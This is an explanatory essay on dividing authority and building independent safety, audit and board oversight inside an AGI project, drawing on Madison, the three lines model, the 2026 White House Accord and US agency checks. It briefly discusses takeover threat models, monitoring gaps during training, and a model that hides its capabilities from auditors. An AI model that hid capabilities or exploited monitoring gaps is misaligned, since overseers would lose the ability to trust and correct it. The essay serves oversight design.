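# Separation of powers and independent safety functions inside an AGI project

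## What separating powers inside one organization means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and an AGI project is an organization building it. Separating powers inside such a project means giving different decisions to different bodies (research, deployment, safety review, audit), so that no body can both decide on an action and judge it. The idea comes from constitutional law, where it applies to states. It is much less clear whether it works inside a single organization, whose units all report to the same leadership.

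In the simplest arrangement, one group of leaders decides which models to train, when to release them and whether they are safe. Engineers may run tests and write memos, but they report to people who have already committed money and set a release date. When several projects compete, a worried engineer can move to another firm, and outside researchers can compare one system with another. Neither is possible with a sole developer, meaning a project with no comparable rival. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to proposing one in 2024 when it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the government puts all AGI development into one project under its direct control. A project might also become the sole developer without being nationalized,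 because if it used most of the computing power required, nobody else could train a frontier model.

Dividing authority could reduce two dangers, the first of which is a reckless or mistaken decision. Leaders who have spent heavily on a training run have an incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favorably, and a sole developer has no competitor to catch the error. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that a central project run without enough caution could damage national security more than the status quo.

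The other danger is that a few people use the project for their own ends. In the most extreme version, a small group uses AI systems to seize control of a state. *AGI and World Government*, from the research organization Forethought, describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI capabilities improve very fast. In that scenario, the first project to build AGI eventually determines what happens next for the world, and it hands power back only if it chooses to. Forethought calls this speculative and says that its likelihood depends on how fast and how concentrated the progress is. Some in the industry are also worried. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, listed AI companies themselves as a tier of risk in a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and wrote that their governance deserves a lot of scrutiny. Fortune (2026) reported that he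 later told a podcast that the concentration of power in a few companies made him uncomfortable and had come about "almost by accident".

These dangers require different checks. A leader who is about to make an honest mistake would want to know, so a competent adviser with access to him may be enough. Advice won't stop a leader who intends to abuse the project, because he already knows what he is doing. In that case, someone must hold stop authority, the power to halt or delay work, and be willing to use it against him.

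### Four terms that people run together

Separation of powers, in the strict sense, only assigns decisions to different bodies. In *The Separation of Powers Is a They, Not an It*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2025) gives the example of Congress making some conduct a crime and a different branch deciding whether to prosecute anyone for it. This protects citizens because two bodies must agree before the state can act against them. Sunstein divides the doctrine into six prohibitions, since none of the three branches may exercise the power of either of the other two.

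Checks and balances are powers that let one body block, delay or undo what another does. The standard example is the president's veto, which departs from strict separation because it gives the executive a share in making law. For that reason, Sunstein holds that his six prohibitions have nothing to do with checks and balances. Jon Michaels, in *An Enduring, Evolving Separation of Powers*, notes in a footnote that separation makes bodies independent while checks make them interdependent. He then uses the terms interchangeably because, he argues, each usually depends on the other. That is reasonable for the US government, but in a company one can easily exist without the other. For example, a safety team can have its own head, floor and budget and still have no way to stop a release.

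Separation of functions is the more modest version, used within a single body. A US agency may write a rule, investigate a firm for breaking it and then hear the case, so long as the employees who investigated do not also decide it. The agency keeps all its powers, and a single head may still run it. This is the form a company can copy most directly. The legal scholar Neal Katyal has argued that rival offices inside the executive branch can restrain a president in a similar way.

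An independent safety function is a unit that judges the risk of the organization's work and does not answer to the people whose work it judges. A safety reviewer whose bonus depends on the head of product has a separate function, but she is not independent when she reviews that person's launch. Large companies often seek this independence through the three lines model, in which risk specialists oversee the operating teams and internal audit oversees both.

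Whether any of these arrangements helps depends on how the institutions behave. Sunstein says that each of his six prohibitions rests on empirical judgments about that behavior, and that these judgments may be wrong. If the second body is lazy, corrupt or controlled by a private group, a rule that requires its consent can be worse than no rule. He also points to an old dispute over whether a failure to act can threaten liberty as much as an action can. In an AGI project, a safety unit may suffer capture, meaning that it comes to serve the interests of those it checks, and its approval then gives a dangerous release credibility it would otherwise lack. Inaction can also do harm, because a unit that can block everything can block an urgent security fix.

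### Madison's argument

James Madison wrote the classic defence of divided power in early 1788, in newspaper essays meant to persuade New Yorkers to adopt the proposed US Constitution. Critics complained that the plan mixed the branches of government. In *The Federalist 47*, Madison (1788) agreed with them that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands is tyranny, whether those powers are held by one person or many, elected or not. But he thought they had misread the French philosopher Montesquieu, their main authority. Montesquieu's model of liberty was the British constitution, under which the king could veto laws and appoint judges but could not make laws alone or act as a judge himself. Madison took this to mean that whoever holds the whole power of one branch must not also hold the whole power of another. He went through the American state constitutions and found none that kept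 the branches entirely apart. Maryland's, for example, declared that they ought to be "forever separate and distinct" but had the legislature appoint the executive.

Some mixing of roles is harmless and may even be necessary. In an AGI project, safety staff could sit in on research meetings and researchers could comment on a safety review, but it would be a mistake to give the people who choose the release date the last word on whether the model is safe.

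Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 48*, then argued that Americans had greatly overrated written boundaries between the branches, which he called "parchment barriers". In the states, the legislature was the strongest branch. Its powers were broad and hard to delimit, so it could disguise an encroachment as ordinary business, and it had influence over the other branches' pay. Madison's first evidence came from Thomas Jefferson, who had governed Virginia. The state's constitution plainly separated the three branches, but judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for keeping their jobs. Jefferson wrote that if the legislature took over their decisions, they were unlikely to oppose it, and that opposition would fail anyway because the legislature could put its decision into a law that bound the other branches.

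Madison's other example was Pennsylvania, where a council of censors met in 1783 and 1784 to determine whether the government had kept to the constitution. Its audit was competent but came after the damage was done. The council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, although the rules required it, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that were supposed to be fixed.

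As a remedy, *The Federalist 51* (Madison, 1788) proposes that the members of each department have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and depend on the others as little as possible for their pay. Without independence in pay, Madison wrote, independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". He made an exception for judges, whom other branches may appoint, because permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. This exception suggests that a company's chief executive could choose the safety chief without undermining that person's independence, provided the chief executive could not later fire them.

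Office-holders also need both the means to resist one another and a personal motive to do it. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." If a person's own standing is tied to the rights of her office, she will defend the office even if she is no better than anyone else. Madison did not think an outright veto was enough, because its holder might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He suggested linking the weaker department with the weaker part of the stronger one, so that it would have an ally there. In a company, this might mean giving the safety chief her own line to a few outside directors.

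Motive is the weaker half of the theory. The University of Louisville's *On the Separation of Powers and Checks and Balances* points out that Madison's essays did not account for political parties that cut across the branches. A legislator may care more about the party than about the legislature. People in companies have similar loyalties. A safety chief who owns shares in the firm and sincerely believes it must reach AGI before someone worse does has strong reasons to approve the firm's plans.

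### A constitution and a hierarchy

Madison thought his principle applied beyond constitutions. He wrote that one could trace it through human affairs "private as well as public", and that it was especially visible in subordinate offices arranged so that each checks the other. But his argument is about branches of government, none of which employs the others. Congress can remove a president or a judge only by impeachment and trial, it may not cut a sitting judge's salary, and the president cannot dissolve Congress.

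In a company, the chief executive can usually dismiss the head of safety, move her staff to other teams, freeze her budget and rewrite the policy that required her signature. A company normally has a board above the chief executive, and a safety unit that reports to the board is better placed than one that reports to him. But that unit still depends on the directors, who get most of their information from executives and may share their wish to go ahead. Virginia as Jefferson described it looks more like a company than anything else in Madison's essays does. In both, powers are separated on paper, but one body controls the jobs of the others and can bind them with its decisions.

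Having no rivals probably makes this worse. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that fewer outsiders would then have the expertise and incentive to expose malpractice, and that any checks inside the project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to go back on. Forethought says it has seen no plan that comes close to explaining what, concretely, would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it had huge amounts of power. It calls the paper a rough research note and says it is very uncertain about the conclusion that centralization is probably bad on balance.

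However, a project without competitors has less reason to hurry, so its leaders lose less from a delay and may accept one more readily. Forethought expects that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, though not necessarily with China. Even *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay on the dangers of a single project, concedes that many developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards. A sole developer may therefore have weaker checks but also less temptation to override them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

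A hierarchy can, in principle, contain checks on its leaders. Michaels describes how US reformers, above all in the 1930s, bypassed the constitutional separation of powers by creating agencies that combined lawmaking, enforcement and adjudication. Lawyers then rebuilt checks at a lower level, giving civil servants and members of the public the tools to resist agency leaders who sidestepped the law. Statutes and courts backed these tools, and an agency head could not repeal a statute. A company, however, can ordinarily amend a safety charter it wrote itself. Much therefore depends on whether a project has any checks that the people at the top cannot undo by themselves.

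### Six questions and a test under pressure

Six questions make it possible to compare bodies as different as a government inspectorate and a company's safety committee.

1. Who appoints and removes the checkers? Removal matters more, if Madison was right about judges.
2. Who pays them? This covers the unit's budget and staff as well as salaries and shares.
3. What may they see? A reviewer who gets only a summary of the test results depends on whoever wrote the summary. With an unreleased model, outsiders cannot fill the gap.
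4. What may they decide? Some checkers can halt work, some can delay it and some can only advise.
5. Whom do they report to? A warning that goes only to the person it concerns can end with him.
6. What happens when leaders overrule them? Leaders may have to give written reasons or notify an outside body, or they may simply proceed.

The answers describe a design, and Virginia's design also looked sound on paper. A check is tested under pressure when the checker says no and the leaders want a yes. Suppose a safety unit finds, a week before a launch, that a model helps users with something dangerous, while the leaders have investors waiting. If the leaders delay the launch or change the model, the check had some force. If they launch on schedule and the head of the unit leaves a month later, it probably had little. Even a hundred earlier approvals, with everyone in agreement, would not have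 shown which of these the organization would do.

Such moments are still hard to interpret. The public mostly learns of a conflict when somebody resigns, sues or testifies, so failures are probably over-represented, and a quiet "no" that everyone accepted may leave no trace. A unit that never refuses anything may be captured, or the leaders may have learned not to bring it proposals it would refuse. A "no" that holds shows that the unit had power, but the unit may still have been wrong, and it sometimes takes years to find out.

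## Designs proposed for a divided AGI project

Banks have long had a smaller version of this problem. Traders understand the risks they take better than anyone else at the bank, but they earn their bonuses by taking them. Many banks, and most listed companies, now divide risk management according to the three lines model. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Schuett (2023) uses the model to argue that companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic should set up an internal audit function, which is standard in other industries.

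### The three lines model

The first line consists of the teams that provide the company's products. In an AI developer, these would be the researchers who train models and the product teams who release them. They remain ultimately responsible for managing risk because only they can change a training run while it is going on.

The second line consists of specialists, who in an AI developer would cover safety, security, law and compliance. They support the operating teams with their expertise, but also monitor and challenge them. These roles are hard to combine because a specialist might help researchers design a test for dangerous capabilities and, days later, have to tell them that their model has failed it.

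Internal audit is the third line, and it takes no part in building or releasing anything. It assesses whether the company's risk management works, rather than judging particular models. If the safety specialists report that a model passed all its tests, an auditor would ask who chose the tests, what happened to the results that looked bad, and whether a failed test has ever delayed a release. Schuett distinguishes this from the looser use of "internal audit" for any check by a company's own staff.

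Internal audit judges management's controls, so it is independent of senior executives and reports to the board of directors, usually through the board's audit committee. If the auditors reported to the chief executive, he could withhold news of a failing control from the directors. The arrangement also gives the directors a source of information other than the executives they supervise. Inspectors general play a comparable role in US government agencies, reporting to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. Outside auditors and regulators, who are even more independent, can add their own assessments.

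The specialists can object and the auditors can report, but none of these roles comes with a veto. A company that adopts the model must still decide who, if anyone, can stop a training run.

Schuett expects internal audit to benefit AI developers. It could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of current risk, and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. An employee who distrusts her team's safety tests could report her concerns to someone outside her chain of command without leaving the company or breaking its secrecy rules.

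Schuett also acknowledges that audits add friction, that senior management can capture the auditors, and that audits only work if the auditors can recognize an ineffective practice. The last limit seems the most serious for AI, since he describes frontier AI risks as inherently difficult to assess and says dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. An auditor can establish that a company ran the tests it promised, but would find it much harder to establish that those tests would catch a model that hides its capabilities.

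The evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial performance. But well-run companies may be more likely to set up good audit units, and the fraud findings may not carry over to AI because fraud usually leaves a trail in the accounts. When he wrote, Schuett knew of no study of how well internal audit would work at a frontier AI developer. He argues that existing practice may not be sufficient, but that developers should not skip "this obvious first step".

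### How to build an audit unit

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) covers what internal auditors should examine, who should employ them, how often they should conduct audits and what information they should see. Gomez, Buick and colleagues wrote it under the AI Governance Taskforce of Arcadia Impact, a London organization.

On what to examine, they separate the model itself, the systems around it and the governance above it.

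| Object of the audit | Examples | How fast findings go stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, refusals, filters on harmful output | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems | Access controls, logging, protection of model weights, incident response | Moderately | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Board oversight, release gates, escalation, override controls | Slowly | Low | Low |

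Gomez and colleagues based the ratings on their judgment rather than on measurements. They consider model audits the most direct, since these examine the source of the danger. But users keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards, and testing a model's behavior doesn't stop a thief from copying its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Audits of the surrounding systems can check whether the logging and alarms work in live use, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills for that. An audit that combines all three would cost the most, but each part could catch failures that the others miss.

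For a divided AGI project, the governance row is the most important one. "Override controls" are the rules on when a leader may set a safety objection aside, and an auditor who examined them could tell the board how often leaders had done so and whether anyone recorded the reasons. Gomez and colleagues rate these findings as slow to go out of date because committees and escalation powers seldom change. That assumption is fair for an insurance company, but if an AGI project's chief executive can quickly reorganize it, an audit only a few months old might describe committees that no longer exist.

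The company could staff the audit unit entirely with employees or hire an outside firm to do all the work. Employees pose less of a security risk when they handle secrets, but they look less independent. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive runs the unit and brings in outside specialists. The executive can then limit what each person sees and show the most sensitive material to the fewest people. The executive also proposes the audit plan and the board approves it, so management cannot, at least on paper, exclude an awkward subject. Gomez and colleagues repeat Schuett's worry that real independence is hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founder.

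It is hard to decide how often to audit because AI companies move faster than auditors do. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. The interval has probably shrunk since. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, put the time between model generations at a matter of weeks in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). At that speed, even a quarterly audit could cover a model that nobody uses any more. The paper proposes varying the frequency, with options ranging from yearly cycles to rapid one-off reviews and continuous auditing. More frequent audits take more time from the researchers and safety staff who answer the auditors' questions.

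Auditors' access can range from policies and organization charts, through internal reports, to staff interviews and incident records, and finally to logs, code and test results. A company might have a policy of monitoring every training run and report internally that it did so, even though someone switched the monitor off in week two. Only an auditor with access to the logs would find out. But each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak, so Gomez and colleagues list ways to contain it, including tiers of access, access that expires, and clean rooms, closed environments where auditors can inspect material without taking it away.

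Outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research test particular models for particular dangers, and other firms certify a company's information security. But according to Gomez and colleagues, there is little evidence that anyone assesses a developer's overall governance or whether it follows its own safety framework, and outside checks largely miss how a company uses a model internally before releasing it. This last gap would matter more with a sole developer, which might keep its best model in-house for a long time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it lets them choose who does the assessing.

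### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a similar scheme in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, reportedly drafted the document (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*), so one of the people it is meant to restrain may have chosen its terms.

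The whole text runs to 308 words. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes its four "layers of controls and audits", under which each company is to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, around areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
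2. An internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended "and that any issues are remediated".
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether they operate as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the teams that operate the controls and the internal and external auditors, to receive reports from all of them, and to ensure that problems are fixed.

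Most of this fits the three lines model. The operating teams and the specialists who monitor them handle the controls. The outside auditor has the same role as the third-party auditors and regulators in Schuett's version, and the board committee resembles the audit committee to which his internal auditors report. The best feature of the Accord, on paper, is that the committee's members would hear directly from the people who run the controls, so a warning could reach the directors without going through the chief executive first.

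The internal team's role is less clear. Internal auditors check whether controls work and operating teams repair them, but the Accord gives this team some responsibility for both. Lawyers read the clause differently, and its wording allows either reading. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the team as verifying that the systems work and remediating the problems it finds. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also has the team "fix any issues". But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the team's job as determining whether problems are being remediated, presumably by somebody else. If Baker Botts and Crowell & Moring are right, the team will test its own repairs, and people who built a monitoring filter will be reluctant to report that it never worked. The board committee is also supposed to oversee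 "internal" auditors, but no other clause creates any, so a company could treat this team as both engineer and auditor.

Of the six questions in the first section, the Accord answers whom the checkers report to. It leaves open who appoints and pays them, what they may see, whether they can stop anything and what happens when leaders overrule them. It calls for an independent auditor but doesn't define independence, an omission Desai (2026) criticizes in *Schellman CEO*. Desai runs a firm that sells this kind of assessment, so she has an interest in strict qualifications for assessors, but she gives a good example of the problem. A developer could hire the firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favorable report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method.

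Nothing in the Accord is enforceable. According to Mondaq, it has no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". Robinson, the former OpenAI safety leader, told the Los Angeles Times that the Accord was "no substitute for hard law".

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* judges that the four commitments go little further than what frontier companies had already promised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had both recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". The companies also promise to meet regularly to establish safety standards, which the newsletter says could be the most important part of the document if it shields them from antitrust law when they discuss slowing down together. The law firm Crowell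 & Moring warns that the meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns, and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination. The firm's caution seems the safer guide, since a voluntary document does not bind private plaintiffs.

Progress since then has mainly been setting dates. On October 4, Trump announced a federal Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials, with 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to discuss how to carry out the Accord. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the resulting timetable. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for implementing the internal controls.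 By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which is a little strange. An auditor hired early could help make the standards stricter, but she would then be auditing against rules she helped write. The companies also only "aim" to hold the committee meeting, although the committee is the only part of the scheme that might be able to overrule a chief executive.

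Parts of the design would not work at all if there were only one developer. That developer would have no other companies to set standards with. Its outside auditor would find it harder to deliver bad news, because it would have no other client at the frontier and losing this one would mean losing the business. A government-run project might have no board in the ordinary sense, and someone would have to decide which officials took the directors' place. Forethought complained in 2024 that no plan it had seen explained what would stop a single powerful project from ignoring its checks, and this complaint also applies to the Accord.

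### A training run in a four-unit project

A hypothetical sole developer has four units and a board with an independent committee. Research trains models, deployment releases them, safety review judges the risks of both, and audit checks whether the other three follow the project's rules. Research wants to start a four-month training run on Monday and has already reserved the chips. During training, the model will write and run its own code. Safety review finds that the monitoring records what the model does on the internet but not on the project's own servers, and that fixing this would take six weeks.

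Suppose the safety review team can only advise. Its head sends the chief executive and the head of research a memo recommending that they delay a run because of a gap in monitoring. The head of research replies that engineers can close the gap during the run. The chief executive, who makes the decision, agrees, and the run starts on Monday. He may be right, since most gaps in monitoring never matter.

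The head of safety review can ask him to reconsider. If she has her own line to the board, she can also write to the directors, but the run continues in the meantime, and research doesn't have to appeal to anyone to keep it going. When the directors meet three weeks later, stopping would mean giving up three weeks of very expensive computing, which makes her memo harder to act on than it was on the first day.

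Hardly anyone else learns of the dispute. Deployment hears nothing until it receives the finished model four months later. It could refuse to release the model, but this would not undo anything the model had already done on the project's servers. Audit will find the memo at its next scheduled review of training controls, possibly a year later. It can then give the board an accurate account of the decision, but nobody can reverse it. Pennsylvania's council of censors was in roughly the same position.

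The project could improve on this without giving safety review any new power. It could require the chief executive to put his reasons for overruling a safety finding in writing and send them to the board committee and to audit the same day. He could still go ahead, but having to sign a statement that he accepts the risk might lead him to ask a few more questions first, which could be enough to prevent an honest mistake.

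If a large run cannot start without safety review's signature, research, rather than safety review, has to appeal when the two disagree, and the run waits during the appeal. The rule works best if the software that allocates the chips enforces it, so that nobody has to stop a run in person.

The result depends largely on who hears that appeal. If it goes to the chief executive, he can sign in place of safety review, and the unit gains only a few days and a written record. If it goes to the independent board committee, the directors learn of the gap before the run begins. The head of research explains what six weeks of idle chips would cost, and the head of safety review explains what the monitoring would miss. Audit, which built neither the model nor the monitoring, can tell the directors whether both accounts are accurate. The committee might order the full delay or allow a smaller run on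 servers isolated from all other systems. An outside evaluator working inside the project could receive the same papers.

This version needs more rules than the advisory one. The project must settle in advance whether a run starts or waits if the committee can't reach a decision. Safety review should have to state what would satisfy it, because otherwise it could hold up a run indefinitely by raising new concerns. Research might split a run into several smaller ones, each just under the size that requires a signature, so audit would have to watch for that. Someone must also be able to approve urgent security fixes outside working hours.

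In the four-unit project, the research unit's engineers would make the repair by extending the monitoring to the servers, and the safety review unit would test the result. Under the Accord, as the two law firms read it, one internal team could both write the missing code and certify that it works, while the whole project waits for the answer. The four commitments also leave open whether a run may go ahead while a known problem remains unfixed.

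Finally, a chief executive who cannot overrule the head of safety review may still be able to replace her with someone who will sign. Requiring her signature would then do little to constrain him, so the committee would need to control her dismissal as well as hear the appeal.

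## Internal critics and separated functions in US executive agencies

A US president, like the chief executive of an AGI project, has authority over most of the people inside the organization who might object to his plans. *Internal Separation of Powers* (Katyal 2006) proposed ways to make those people harder to ignore. Some of the proposed mechanisms already existed, so there is evidence of how they worked in practice. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration and the Supreme Court weakened several of the protections these mechanisms rely on.

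### Katyal's argument

Katyal argues that Congress no longer fits Madison's assumption that each branch will defend its own power out of ambition. Congress authorized military force within a week of the September 11, 2001 attacks and passed the PATRIOT Act about six weeks after them. But it passed no law on detaining US citizens or on trying suspected terrorists before military commissions, and it stayed silent when President George W. Bush accepted thinly reasoned legal views of the Geneva Conventions. Katyal assumes for the sake of argument that the president had the legal power to do all this, but objects that no second body had agreed to it.

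Katyal reasons that if the president is going to make the major decisions anyway, the next best thing is to divide the executive branch against itself. He wants the democratic legitimacy of elected leaders and the expertise of career officials to work without undermining each other.

He would start by giving agencies overlapping responsibilities, so that the State and Defense Departments, for example, have to convince each other before the government acts. Career officials would also need enough job protection to disagree without fear.

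Finally, someone neutral would have to settle the resulting disputes. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel is supposed to do this for legal questions, but it also advises the president. In his shorter essay, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), Katyal argues that this tempts the office to tell the president what he wants to hear, and he lists several of its opinions on detainees that the Supreme Court later rejected. Katyal was not a neutral observer, since he was lead counsel against the government in one of those cases. He would give the job of settling disputes to a new Director of Adjudication, whose decisions the president could override.

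### Objections to it

Katyal offers the override as an answer to concerns about speed and democratic control. Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, had argued that only the president can bring about comprehensive, coherent change in the agencies, and that his power to overrule bureaucrats energizes policy. Katyal replies that her argument depends on Congress overseeing the president, which it typically does when the opposing party controls it. He agrees that speed matters in a crisis, but thinks presidents have used it as an excuse too often.

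He also admits that officials may give in early if they expect the president to overrule or fire them. Reports to Congress are supposed to deter the president from overruling them. This is the weakest step, because the argument starts from the premise that Congress doesn't use what it knows. Katyal's shorter essay offers two partial fixes that rely on people the president can't fire. The minority party could hold hearings, and courts could refuse to defer to the president's reading of a treaty unless it had gone through internal checks.

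Three scholars published replies to Katyal that autumn. William Howell wrote about political checks, and Christopher Yoo asked whether "interagency dialogue" could serve as the new separation of powers. One reason to doubt this is that two agencies that argue with each other still answer to the same president. M. Elizabeth Magill's reply, "Can Process Cure Substance?", raises a harder question for Katyal, because a careful procedure can end in exactly the policy that the leaders wanted.

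Margo Schlanger's *Infiltrate the NSA* describes a case of this. In March 2004, Deputy Attorney General James Comey refused to reauthorize a program that collected data about Americans' internet communications. Two of the president's aides then went to the hospital where Attorney General John Ashcroft was a patient, but he also refused to sign. This was a real refusal under pressure, by the standard of the first section, but it only paused the collection. Four months later, at Comey and Ashcroft's urging, the secret surveillance court reinterpreted the law to allow the same program. Judges now supervised it, which was some improvement, but Schlanger considers the gain for civil liberties little more than symbolic. The lawyers had asked whether the program was lawful, and nobody had to ask whether its benefits justified its harms. A safety team that only checks compliance with the company's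 own policy could approve a dangerous training run in the same way.

### Keeping investigators out of the decision

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires federal agencies to follow the separation of functions described in the first section. In formal hearings, the Act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide that case or a factually related one, except as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings. The official who hears the evidence also may not work under the investigators' supervision. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawyer who argues at a hearing that a company broke the law can't then help the judge draft the ruling.

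An AGI project could easily copy this separation of functions, which would work without requiring unusual courage from anyone. The researchers who trained a model would answer the safety reviewers' questions on the record but have no part in writing the verdict.

However, the Act exempts the agency's leadership. The FTC's commissioners can vote to bring a complaint and later decide the appeal. The rule therefore limits the influence of overeager subordinates on a decision, but it doesn't prevent a leader who has already made up his mind from deciding the case. A chief executive who approves the budget for a training run and then hears the safety unit's appeal is in the same position as the commissioners.

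### The Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel lets employees anywhere in the world send a cable to the department's highest levels when they disagree with a policy. It gives them no power over the decision, but their immediate superiors can't block the cable. Katyal reports that the department often promotes people who use the channel, though he gives no figures. He attributes the quality of the Foreign Service to its career system, which rewards good work and requires managers to leave if they aren't promoted within a set number of years.

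A company could set up the same channel quickly, but employees would take longer to believe it was safe. The State Department's example has become less reassuring, because people who fear for their jobs have one more reason to keep quiet. The department sent out layoff notices in 2025, and in January 2026 a federal judge let them stand, calling it "a very close call", according to Bloomberg Government's *State Department Layoff Notices Can Remain in Effect, Judge Says* (2026). The ruling was about the terms of a freeze on layoffs, not dissent.

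### An office with influence but no authority

When Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, it included an Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties to examine the department's conduct. Schlanger's *Offices of Goodness* (2013) treats it as the model of a type of office that promotes a value in tension with its agency's main mission. A safety team at an AI developer fits this description well. Schlanger ran the Homeland Security office from 2010 to 2012, so she has inside knowledge of it but also an interest in defending her record there.

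*Institutionalizing Rights in the National Security Executive* (Sinnar, 2015) describes the office's resources and powers. The office had a head appointed by the president, 104 staff in 2014 and a budget of just over $20 million. A 2007 law entitled it to access the documents and people it needed, but it could not issue subpoenas. It reported to Congress every quarter, although the department had to clear its testimony. It had no power to stop a program, so it relied on seats in working groups, comments on drafts, investigations of complaints and published reviews.

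This often wasn't enough. Customs and Border Protection wanted to search travelers' laptops and phones without any specific suspicion. The office reviewed the practice in 2011 and won some procedural changes, such as having agents record their reasons for a search. But it accepted that requiring suspicion could harm operations, citing what it called "noteworthy" success stories from agents' hunches. Sinnar finds no sign that the office checked those stories against data. Schlanger has defended the recommendations. None of the office's first three heads had worked on national security, and former staff told Sinnar that this was why law enforcement agencies did not respect the office. Safety reviewers who can't test a researcher's technical claims would have the same difficulty.

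The office gained its most significant power through outside pressure. In 2009, it objected to an intelligence bulletin on right-wing extremism, but the department issued the bulletin anyway. Congressional Republicans were furious when they heard of it, and the department told the office to review the department's intelligence reports from then on. The office has since reviewed thousands of them.

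Schlanger sees two ways for such an office to fail. Its agency can ignore it, or its staff can gradually adopt their colleagues' views. She concludes that the office's influence and its staff's commitment both depend on outside reinforcement from Congress, the White House, courts, advocacy groups or other agencies. Secrecy prevents much of this help. The National Security Agency's civil liberties office, which opened in 2014, hired five of its first six staff from within the agency, partly because outsiders would have waited months for clearance. The office also can't win concessions by offering to endorse a program publicly if the public doesn't know the program exists. An AGI project that kept its best models secret would put its safety staff in a similar position.

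Adrian Vermeule, who reviewed Schlanger's article for Jotwell, was struck more by the power of these offices than by their fragility. He argues that agencies often neglect a value because nobody involved in a decision thinks of it, so someone who raises it can change the result without any formal power. But he adds that such offices may be helpless against deliberate abuse, as any adviser without the authority to stop a decision would be.

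### The test of 2025 and 2026

On March 21, 2025, the Department of Homeland Security announced that it would close its civil rights office and two ombudsman offices and fire nearly all their employees, according to Public Citizen's case page, *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*. Public Citizen and its co-counsel, Democracy Forward, represent the nonprofits that sued. Democracy Forward quotes a department spokesperson as saying that the offices had "obstructed immigration enforcement by adding bureaucratic hurdles", a charge that can be made against any office whose job is to constrain an agency.

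The statute preserved the civil rights office's legal existence but not its ability to do its work. At a hearing on May 23, the day more than 300 dismissals were to take effect, the judge declined to suspend them and instead ordered the department to post notices that the offices remained open. Government Executive (2025) reported that the notices said each office "continues to exist and will perform its statutorily required functions", while the layoffs went ahead. In January 2026, the nonprofits asked the court to rule that dissolving the offices was unlawful. The following month, 22 Democratic members of Congress put the cut in the civil rights office's staff at 85 percent.

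Job protection weakened more broadly. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the government to move career officials in policy-influencing posts into a category with fewer safeguards against dismissal. In March, he fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He cited none of these grounds and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

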